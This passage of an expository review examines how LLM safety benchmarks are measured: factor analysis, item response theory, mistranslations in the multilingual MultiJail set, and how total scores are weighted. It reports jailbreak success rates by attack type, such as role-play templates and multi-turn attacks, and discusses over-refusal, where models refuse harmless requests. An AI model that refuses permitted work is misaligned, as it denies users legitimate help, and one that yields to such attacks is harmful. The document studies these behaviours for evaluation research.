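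The pattern of weakest categories doesn't require a second trait either. Lower-ranked models usually did worst on Non-Manipulation rather than Robustness, and a single factor F can produce this switch if it affects the two categories by different amounts. For example, let

Non-Manipulation = 3.5 + 0.75F and Robustness = 3.6 + 0.4F

A strong model at F = 1.5 scores 4.6 on Non-Manipulation and 4.2 on Robustness, while a weak model at F = −1.5 scores 2.4 and 3.0. The strong model scores lower on Robustness and the weak model scores lower on Non-Manipulation, even though F alone determines all four scores.

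The loadings are better evidence of a separate trait. Prefill attacks and instruction hierarchy (following the system prompt over the user when they conflict) load weakly on the common factor, which leaves 76% and 82% of their variance unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance is random error, and some could be a narrower trait that parallel analysis missed.

The order of developers also changes between the overall scores and Robustness. Anthropic's three models average 4.55 on the published overall scores and OpenAI's four average 4.08, but on Robustness OpenAI's models average 4.43 and Anthropic's 3.92. If ordinary behaviour and resistance to attack were the same trait, the order should not reverse by half a point. But there are only three or four models per developer, and Petrova and Burden warn against strong conclusions from such small groups. The comparison also doesn't cleanly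 separate plain requests from attacks, because the other five categories include pressure over several turns too.

### Ceilings lower the correlation

If the plain requests are saturated, plain and attack scores can correlate weakly even when they measure the same trait.

Suppose that a single trait fully determines both scores. Each condition has 264 prompts, and under attack the true safe rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives a reliability (the share of variance that is real) of 0.96. If the random error in a safe rate p is about √(p(1 − p)/264), the expected correlations are:

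| Average safe rate, plain | True standard deviation | Reliability of plain scores | Expected correlation with attack scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 3 points | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 98% | 1 point | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 99.5% | 0.3 points | 0.32 | 0.56 |

In the last row, a researcher could easily mistake a correlation of 0.56 for evidence of two traits.

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark shows how little models can differ on plain requests. Only three of 192 replies (1.56%) to plain requests about violent crimes were unsafe, so at least five of the eight models had a perfect score and cannot be ranked against one another on that hazard. Under attack, the unsafe rate rose to 16.67%. The choice of prompts contributed to the low rate for plain requests. Maple and colleagues kept prompts that had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of 12 models, but then favoured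 those that most models had handled safely, because an attack can only have an effect where a model would otherwise reply safely.

Attack prompts can saturate too. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed 77 models on HarmBench's direct requests and on AnthropicRedTeam, a set of human-written adversarial dialogues. On HarmBench, 19 models had safe rates of at least 0.95, while 67 were above 0.95 on AnthropicRedTeam. An old or easy attack may therefore separate current models less well than a hard plain request.

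Spagliardi and colleagues found that IRT abilities still distinguish these models. On AnthropicRedTeam, the estimated abilities of the 67 range from 1.19 to 6.06. This helps to order models near the ceiling, but it cannot restore information that the replies lack. The information that one prompt provides about a model's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of a safe reply. At P = 0.5 this is 0.25a², and at P = 0.95 it is 0.0475a². A developer would need about five times as many prompts to measure the second model equally precisely.

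### Different attacks, different weaknesses

Resistance to attack may itself consist of several traits. In Maple and colleagues' results, attacks that use role-play or templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encoding tricks and small wording changes, had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, close to the 11.08% rate for plain requests. Some disguises work only on models capable enough to understand them, so a weak model can look robust. If a suite averages all attacks together, its ranking of models depends on how many of each kind it includes.

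*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested how much safety training changes which attacks succeed. It compared pairs of models whose training differed only in the safety examples used for fine-tuning. The paired models' vulnerability to the same prompts had a correlation of 0.82 on 1,212 human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench but only 0.39 on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. If both models resisted attacks through the same trait, and each prompt were equally difficult for both, the prompts most likely to break one model should usually be the most likely to break the other.

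The WildJailbreak result suggests that changing the training data can alter the difficulty of particular prompts, which is a form of differential item functioning. The evidence covers only three base models and one alternative set of safety data, and the researchers separated the two prompt sources only after seeing the results. The correlations are also computed across prompts, so they don't show whether the models' overall ranking would change.

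Attack success also depends on the length of the conversation. The security vendor Cisco reported that, across 15 closed models, success rates changed by −35 to +55 percentage points when attacks ran over several turns instead of one.

A better test would give several dozen models from many developers the same requests plainly and under attack, using requests that some models fail even when asked plainly. Researchers could then split the requests into two halves and score each model on each half in each condition. If the plain scores agreed with the attack scores about as well as the two halves agreed with each other within each condition, one trait would be enough to explain both. Adding harmless requests in the same attack formats would show whether the most resistant models recognise harm or refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

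## Does the structure hold across model families and languages?

The factor analyses described so far pool models from many developers, and nearly all use English prompts. A factor that appears in such a sample may be absent among one developer's models, or may depend on different prompts in Swahili than in English. Psychologists face the same problem when they give one questionnaire in several countries, so they check it for measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group.

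### Three levels of invariance

Suppose that a score in each group follows

score = intercept + loading × F + error

where F is the trait. Researchers usually check three levels of invariance, and each level also requires everything in the rows above it:

| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which scores load on which factor | Whether the suite measures the same kinds of trait |
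| Metric | The loadings | The size of differences between models, and how the trait relates to other measures |
| Scalar | The intercepts, or item difficulties | The average level of the trait in each group |

For example, if the loading is 10 points per unit of the trait in English and 5 in Swahili, two models one unit apart on the trait differ by 10 points in English and 5 in Swahili. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the models behave more alike in Swahili. If the loadings match but the intercept is 90 in English and 80 in Swahili, every model scores 10 points lower in Swahili, although none is less safe in that language.

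In item response theory, discrimination corresponds to the loading and difficulty to the intercept. A prompt whose difficulty differs between groups shows differential item functioning. Stewart and colleagues looked for this in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Mistranslation can create a gap in safety scores between languages without a real difference in safety. MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, includes a question about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. The Bengali version asks how to heat the car. Only 42.9% of the replies in Bengali counted as safe, far fewer than the English results would predict, but explaining how to warm up a car does not help anyone steal it. In the Chinese version of another prompt, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

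### MultiJail in ten languages

These examples come from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a Stanford study published in May 2026. MultiJail has 315 requests in 18 harm categories, each in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers tested 16 models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They describe all of them as closed, although DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Running each model with up to four settings for randomness gave 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times:

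61 × 315 × 10 × 10 = 1,921,500 replies

Repeating each prompt matters because a model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. In simulated data with a single true factor, the first component explained 24% of the variance with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten. GPT-5.2 judged the replies, and two human raters agreed with its safe or unsafe verdicts on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

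The researchers then fitted a multi-group IRT model:

P(safe_ijL = 1) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

Here i is the prompt, j the model configuration and L the language.

- **θ_j** is the configuration's general robustness.
- **δ_jL** is how much more or less robust that configuration is in language L.
- **β_i** is the hardness of the prompt in English.
- **γ_L** is the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts.
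- **τ_iL** is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, which the researchers call the cross-lingual safety gap.
- **α_i** is the prompt's discrimination.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For a prompt with α = 2 and β = 0 and a configuration with θ = 1, the probability of a safe reply in English is σ(2), or 0.88. In a language with γ = 0.3, where the configuration's δ is −0.2, the probability falls to σ(2 × (0.8 − 0.3)), or 0.73. If the translation also has a τ of 1, it falls to 0.27. Only the drop from 0.88 to 0.73 reflects the model and the language in general. If every τ were zero, the prompts would keep the same relative difficulty in all ten languages.

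The data alone cannot separate γ_L from the τ values, because adding a constant to γ_L and subtracting it from every τ_iL leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts, whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and kept their τ values close to zero. They also used a prior that shrinks most other τ values towards zero.

In simulations where half of the prompts had a gap and every gap made the prompt harder, 60% of the prompts chosen as anchors had a gap, which is worse than the 50% expected from random selection. When the simulated gaps were a mix of positive and negative, similar to the mix in the real estimates, the figure was 27%.

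The model also gives each prompt one discrimination for all ten languages, so it assumes metric invariance without testing it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this assumption. It fitted separate IRT models to each language version of a mathematics benchmark and of MMLU, using about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between languages was about 0.5 for item difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination. Estimates from two halves of the sample agreed well within a language, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

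Dhar and colleagues also found that 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the MMLU items they tested were significantly easier or harder than in English. Model rankings were more stable. When half of the items were chosen using results in one language, they ranked unseen models in another language much as the full benchmark did, with correlations of 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU. These benchmarks test capability, and results for refusals may differ.

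### Which languages and prompts lose safety

Earlier studies found that models are less safe in languages with little training data. GPT models often followed this pattern in MultiJail, with their highest unsafe rates in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's non-reasoning configurations gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones.

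The researchers checked whether Grok looks safer in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of its replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and excluding those replies changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

The 22 configurations come from only six of the 16 models, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. On XSafety, another multilingual dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were also least safe in English, but they were not the same 22, with eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. The reversal is probably real, but whether a given model shows it seems to depend partly on the prompts.

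Language models' robustness rankings are mostly similar across languages. The researchers refitted the IRT model nine times, each time replacing English with a different reference language. Because θ is a model's robustness in the reference language, each fit ranks the models for a different language. The rankings correlated at 0.88 on average.

The list of problem prompts was less stable. The lists of the 100 largest gaps for two reference languages had about 55 entries in common, a Jaccard index of 0.38.

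*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports the more familiar pattern of somewhat lower raw scores on non-English prompts for most models. Scores dropped by 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.08 for Llama 3 8B on a scale from 0 to 1. Without estimates for individual prompts, nobody can tell how much of these drops comes from the models rather than from changes in the prompts.

In the MultiJail study, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages. The largest gaps were mainly in physical harms such as theft and weapons, while discrimination and self-harm had smaller gaps. The researchers suggest that concrete concepts transfer less reliably between languages than abstract ones.

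However, theft leads the list because of one prompt. Among the 100 largest gaps, 18 concern theft, with an average τ of 4.02. The hot-wiring question accounts for at least eight of these, one for each of eight languages, and those eight add up to 51.5. The other ten average

(18 × 4.02 − 51.5) / 10 = 2.1

which would put theft near the bottom of the list. Mistranslation may not be the whole explanation for the hot-wiring prompt, since the gap in Thai is almost as large as in Bengali and the researchers do not list the Thai version among the severe mistranslations.

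Native speakers checked all 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and rated 40 of the translations as poor or unintelligible. These had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The native speakers also examined 30 well-translated prompts with large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a request for a US Social Security number.

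### Does one factor among harmful requests say much about a whole suite?

Before fitting a single θ for each configuration, the researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure was 0.942. This statistic compares the correlations between scores with the correlations that remain after controlling for all the other scores. A value near 1 means that broad factors, not isolated pairs, produce the correlations. The data therefore suit factor analysis, but a suite with several broad traits could also get a high value.

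The evidence for a single factor is that the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, when the researchers required a ratio of at least 3. In Petrova and Burden's analysis of 37 behaviours, the same ratio is 7.7 (60.2 / 7.8).

The residuals also support a single factor. Yen's Q₃ is the correlation between two prompts after subtracting what the fitted IRT model predicts for each. If language models had a separate ability for each kind of harm, prompts in the same category would remain correlated. The average Q₃ was 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between them, both far below the usual warning level of 0.2.

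Three features of the data weaken the result:

- **Few distinct models.** Configurations of one model behave almost identically. Their θ values differed by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 between different models with similar unsafe rates. The factor analysis therefore has about 16 independent models at most.
- **One unusual family.** Grok's unsafe rates ran from 5.3% to 28.1%, while no configuration from another family exceeded 11.8%. If Grok's non-reasoning models do worse on every kind of harm, they could produce much of the first eigenvalue by themselves. The researchers do not report a factor analysis without Grok.
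- **Pooled languages.** They report one analysis for all ten languages together, so they did not test whether each language has the same single factor. This leaves even configural invariance unconfirmed.

The eigenvalue ratio on XSafety was only 3.31, which the researchers call borderline. XSafety covers other kinds of prompt, including attempts to hijack a model's goal, so it may measure more than one trait. Random variation could also have lowered the ratio, because the researchers collected only one reply per prompt.

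These results provide little evidence about suites that combine refusal with truthfulness and bias. Even MultiJail's discrimination and misinformation categories consist of requests that a model should decline. A model that refuses to write a racist joke may still rely on a stereotype in a BBQ question or repeat a popular falsehood in TruthfulQA. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined harmful requests with tests of truthfulness and over-refusal, a single factor fitted badly.

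MultiJail, like other sets of harmful requests, can't separate recognising harm from refusing readily. It contains some harmless prompts by accident, and GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or open to a benign reading. One asks how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card, and a model that refuses is scored as safe. The single factor in MultiJail could therefore be the refusal strictness that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, measured in ten languages.

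### Response patterns by developer

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested whether models from one developer respond alike across many kinds of behaviour. It compared 18 models from six developers on 18 dimensions, including several forms of sycophancy, overconfidence and false balance (treating a weak position as equal to a strong one). Each item is a short passage with four blanks. One blank has five options ordered from 1 to 5 on the dimension, and the other three are decoys to hide the purpose of the test.

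On 14 of the dimensions, one end of the scale is a clear fault. Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers with results on all of them and measured agreement between the 14 rankings with Kendall's W, which was 0.527. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of

(14 × 0.527 − 1) / 13 = 0.49

Anthropic had the fewest faults on average (mean rank 1.6), followed by OpenAI, Mistral, Google and Meta (4.5). On three dimensions without a correct answer, such as attitudes towards existing institutions, Kendall's W was 0.289, slightly below the one third expected from three random rankings. However, three rankings are too few to rule out a pattern.

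The 14 dimensions overlap. Five measure sycophancy, and false balance appears twice, the second time with its scale reversed. Without the sycophancy dimensions and the duplicate, W recomputed from the published ranks is 0.46 for the remaining eight, so the order of the developers does not depend on the repeated content.

Models from the same developer still vary a lot. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accounts for much of Meta's low position, and without it Meta moves from fifth to third on emotional sycophancy and false balance. On most dimensions, the spread of developer averages was between 0.84 and 2.09 times the spread of models within a developer. With about three models per developer, chance alone would give a ratio of about 1/√3, or 0.58, so developers do differ, but a model's developer only roughly predicts its behaviour.

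Newer models also had fewer faults than their predecessors in 26 of 30 comparisons, but the comparisons cover only four pairs of models. Developers' positions may change as they replace their models.

If developers consistently rank in the same order, that alone could produce a general factor in a pooled sample, as may have happened in Petrova and Burden's data. Bosnjakovic did not fit an IRT model or test how many factors the items measure, so we can't tell from his study whether this happens.

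The MultiJail study came closer to a test by family, estimating the IRT model from four families and using it to predict results for the fifth. The predictions had an AUC of 0.834, where 0.5 is chance, so much of the order of difficulty among prompts carries over to an unseen family. The four families' average safe rate for each prompt in each language was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.863. This is unsurprising because the IRT model had no data to estimate the new family's robustness. The test does not show whether the new family has the same factors.

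### What a test by model family would need

No study covered here fits the factor structure of a safety suite separately for each developer, for open and closed models, or for models with and without reasoning. The available comparisons use average scores. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the median violation rate was 23.7% for 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight models. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) found that most models resisted attacks better with reasoning turned on, while in *AIR-BENCH Live* the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored slightly lower than the non-reasoning V3.2 (0.48 against 0.52). These results don't show whether the groups share a factor structure, because loadings can match or differ regardless of the gap in average scores.

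The largest existing dataset is too small for a test by developer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list 36 Qwen models and 19 from Mistral among their 192, but they fitted one factor solution to a pooled sample of 134. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.54 among the 36 Qwen models. By Fisher's formula, the smallest difference in z that would be significant at the 5% level against 19 Mistral models is

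1.96 × √(1/33 + 1/16) = 0.60

The test would detect a difference only if the correlation among the Mistral models fell to about zero. The difference would have to be even larger if models within each family are related.

A comparison of open and closed models is more realistic. If 40 of the 134 models were closed, a correlation of 0.54 among the open models would differ significantly from a correlation of about 0.22 or lower among the closed ones. Each group would need models from many developers. Otherwise, a difference between, say, OpenAI and Qwen could look like a difference between closed and open models.

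To test whether the structure holds across open and closed models, researchers would also have to compare unstandardised loadings, not correlations. Closed models' safety scores often span a narrower range, as in the study of robotic health attendants, and this lowers correlations even when the loadings are the same. The prompts would have to be hard enough for the closed models to fail some and easy enough for the open models to pass some. Researchers could then fit one factor model with equal loadings in both groups and another with loadings that can differ, and check which better predicts the scores of unseen language models.

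*Breaking Agent Backbones* warns that companies often put extra filters around closed models, while open models usually run without them. To compare the models themselves, researchers would need to access the closed models without these filters or add similar filters to the open ones.

Reasoning is the easiest of the three to study, because many models can run with it on or off. Researchers can then compare each model with itself, as they do across languages, so differences in training do not affect the comparison. A study would need several dozen such models from different developers, each answering the same prompts several times in both modes. The prompts would need to cover truthfulness, bias and over-refusal as well as harmful requests, because a set of only harmful requests, like MultiJail, could show only whether refusal remains a single factor.

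## Is a single total score still defensible?

HELM Safety averages its five benchmarks into one number, and other suites publish similar totals. If a suite measures several things, the usefulness of its total depends on what the total is meant to represent.

In a reflective reading, one trait causes all the scores, and the total estimates that trait. Under this common factor model, averaging many scores cancels much of the error. Kearns describes capabilities this way. Nobody can measure mathematical reasoning directly, but several tests of it should share a signal.

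In a formative reading, the total is an index that its makers build from parts they have chosen:

T = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p

In a cost-of-living index, rent and the price of bread need not rise together, and no hidden trait has to cause both. Statisticians choose the goods and weight them by what households spend on them.

If one trait causes every benchmark score, dropping a benchmark makes the estimate of that trait noisier but doesn't change what it means. If the total is an index, changing its parts or weights changes what the number means, as Kruasom (2026) explains in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*. XSTest is the only one of HELM Safety's five benchmarks that tests for over-refusal, so a total without it would be a different index.

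### What several factors rule out

Factor analysis tests the reflective reading. The eight benchmark abilities in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues correlate at 0.10 on average, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of

8 × 0.10 / (1 + 7 × 0.10) = 0.47

compared with 0.978 for Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours. An average of the eight is therefore a poor estimate of any single trait.

The formative reading does not need the parts to correlate, so these results do not refute it. An audit of a business index, *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant*, likewise notes that its findings about a latent trait do not automatically apply to the published composite score.

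However, a suite isn't a good index just because its benchmarks correlate weakly. In *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, the management researcher Edwards (2011) points out that low correlations may only mean that someone designed poor measures of one trait. Developers therefore can't use the correlations to decide what the total score is for.

Edwards also rejects formative measurement altogether. He compares it to a survey question that asks for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and cooperation. Nobody can tell which of the three produced the answer, and asking three separate questions doesn't help if the researcher then adds up the replies. The stated weights don't settle the meaning either, because the part that varies most can dominate the total, as HarmBench does in HELM Safety. Suppose that a suite gives equal weights to five uncorrelated benchmarks, one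 with a standard deviation of 0.20 and four with 0.02. The first accounts for

0.20² / (0.20² + 4 × 0.02²) = 96%

of the variance in the total, although its stated weight is 20%.

This argument is strong against using a total score to explain why models behave as they do, but weaker against using one to choose a model, because the buyer has to trade the dimensions off against one another anyway. Publishing the component scores next to the total removes most of the ambiguity.

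### Averaging scores that point in opposite directions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested which composites, or averages of their benchmarks, are internally consistent. They computed the mean signed correlation among the benchmarks in each composite. They then used an adaptive test to select 25 items for each held-out model and checked how well the resulting scores reproduced the models' ranking on the full composite.

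| Composite | Mean signed correlation | Ranking recovered from 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and reversed OR-Bench-Hard | +0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | +0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | +0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | +0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, as scored | +0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, as scored | −0.18 | 0.79 |

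The top and bottom rows contain the same three benchmarks. As scored, the correlations between the three pairs average

(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) / 3 = −0.18

and reversing OR-Bench-Hard changes both minus signs, which gives +0.78. The reversal also changes how much the composite varies. For standardised scores, the variance of the average is 0.21 as scored and 0.85 after the reversal. The models are then much further apart, and 25 noisy items can put them in order more reliably.

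Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that developers should check the direction of each score before they try to reduce the number of items, because an efficient estimate of an incoherent composite is still incoherent. This is right under the reflective reading. But the reversed composite measures refusal strictness, so a program that refused every request would get the highest score. The composite as scored rewards what a buyer wants, which is a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. It resembles d′, which also subtracts one refusal rate from the other. Its lower recovery shows that it is harder to estimate with few items, but is little evidence of whether it is worth estimating.

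The balance of the composite is a more serious problem, since two of its members reward refusing and only one rewards answering. From the published correlations, the standardised average correlates with its own member OR-Bench-Hard at

((1 − 0.77 − 0.67) / 3) / √0.21 = −0.32

so models with a higher total tend to answer fewer harmless requests. Giving OR-Bench-Hard half of the weight would turn this correlation into +0.39.

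### Equal totals, opposite profiles

Here are two invented models with pass rates on the same three benchmarks:

| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95% | 93% | 40% | 76% |
| Model Q | 70% | 68% | 90% | 76% |

Model P refuses nearly everything that looks dangerous, including 60% of the harmless requests. Model Q answers almost all of the harmless requests and 31% of the harmful ones. A company building a homework helper for children might prefer P, and a toxicology laboratory might prefer Q, but both have the same total score.

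The tie could also break if the suite added a third benchmark of harmful requests. If P scored 94% on it and Q 69%, P would lead by 80.5% to 74.3%, although the added benchmark would measure almost nothing new. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to unweighted averages both because they count similar benchmarks several times and because they hide the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

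Equal weights look neutral. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a suite for AI agents that control robots, defends them as a default that favours no dimension, while admitting that nobody has calibrated its 22 weights against evidence. The example shows why that defence is weak. Suppose that one in 100 of the requests covered by these benchmarks is harmful, and that answering a harmful request does k times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. In 100 requests, P then does 0.06k + 99 × 0.60 units of damage and Q does 0.31k + 99 × 0.10. The two are equal when

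k = 99 × 0.50 / 0.25 = 198

A suite that ranks P and Q equal is in effect using this figure, whether or not its developers ever considered it.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest basing part of the weighting on data by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests involving hate or toxicity. Although these rates are similar, after the adjustment the model would respond to about one harmful self-harm request in every 90,000 queries and one hateful or toxic request in every 15,000.

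Even when a total score's weights are documented, the score may not measure what a reader wants to know. Yu and colleagues also built an index of potential harm to American teenagers who discuss mental health with chatbots. It combines the quality of the replies with the severity of the problem, how common it is, and how many teenagers use each platform. For suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's burden was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, though the same share of each model's replies, 12.5%, fell below the "Good" standard. Most of the difference comes from platform share, which they put at 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Claude Sonnet 5. The index is useful to a public health agency but would mislead a parent choosing a chatbot.

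### Testing the weights

Some developers check how much their rankings depend on the weights. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) combines three measures of how reliably a language model judges safety and ranks four judges under 2,000 random sets of weights. GPT-5.4-mini came first almost every time because it was better than the others on all three measures. If the weights for P and Q were drawn the same way, with every combination equally likely, P would come first in five draws out of nine, and which of the two came first would depend only on the weights.

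*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), which covers reasoning rather than safety, offers different weights for different uses. Two of its six measures correlated at 0.928, so it gives one of them a much lower weight to avoid counting the same signal twice. A factor analysis can guide the weights in this way even if nobody believes in a general factor.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), giving each benchmark equal weight changed the ranking of some models, especially on the negative measures. GLM-5.2 was near the bottom on the pooled positive measures but had the best positive score on creativity support. ImpactBench recommends publishing totals with the individual benchmark results and a sensitivity analysis.

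### A short test for each factor

Reporting separate scores need not require more testing than reporting a total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors, choosing items that separate models well across the whole range of ability. The 75 items are about 1.5% of the suite. They selected the items using three quarters of the language models, tried them on the remaining quarter, and repeated this over 20 random splits. For comparison, they drew random sets of 25 items with the same mix of benchmarks.

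| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Ranking, chosen items | Ranking, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Error is the root mean square error in predicting the full score, and the ranking columns give the rank correlation with the full result. Careful selection helps most with the truthfulness ranking and hardly at all with contextual harm. Separate tests also work better than one pooled test. When the team spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

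Adaptive tests need even fewer items for a single benchmark. About ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer, and with 50 items, random selection predicted the scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Across six safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues found that short tests cut the number of items by at least 80% wherever they could reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full test.

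Both studies judge a short test by how well it agrees with the full benchmark, so a short test inherits the full benchmark's faults. If string matching wrongly counts apologetic phrasing as refusal on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a good 25-item version will make the same error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model's behaviour in real use may not match its score on the full benchmark, and that items which separate today's models may not separate later ones. The random splits probably also make the results look better than they should, because many of the held-out models are closely related to models used to choose the items.

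### What suites report

Current practice is far from either kind of total. Yu and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates, which treat every failure as equally bad. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by prior research, industry standards or usage policies. The others rely on their developers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Just 38% of benchmarks base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

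Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most test capabilities, and only 8.1% concern alignment. Developers define what they measure as a composite of several abilities in 61.2% of the benchmarks and as a single whole in 36.5%. They give evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to in 53.4%, and use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models in 16.0%.

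Neither review counted how many developers justify the weights in a total score. The severity figures are the closest evidence, since a severity scale is also a set of weights, and they suggest that few do. The percentages are approximate. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, and two reviewers who coded the same papers for Bean and colleagues agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

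The reviewers' advice fits both readings. Yu and colleagues write that safety "is not a unitary concept" and ask developers to name the harms they test, define each one and state whose values the scoring reflects. They criticise HarmBench for reporting one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask developers to identify the sub-components of what they measure and test each separately, but they accept that combining several measures of one concept can help when no single measure is adequate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that anyone extending a suite must first show that the new benchmark measures something the existing ones do not.
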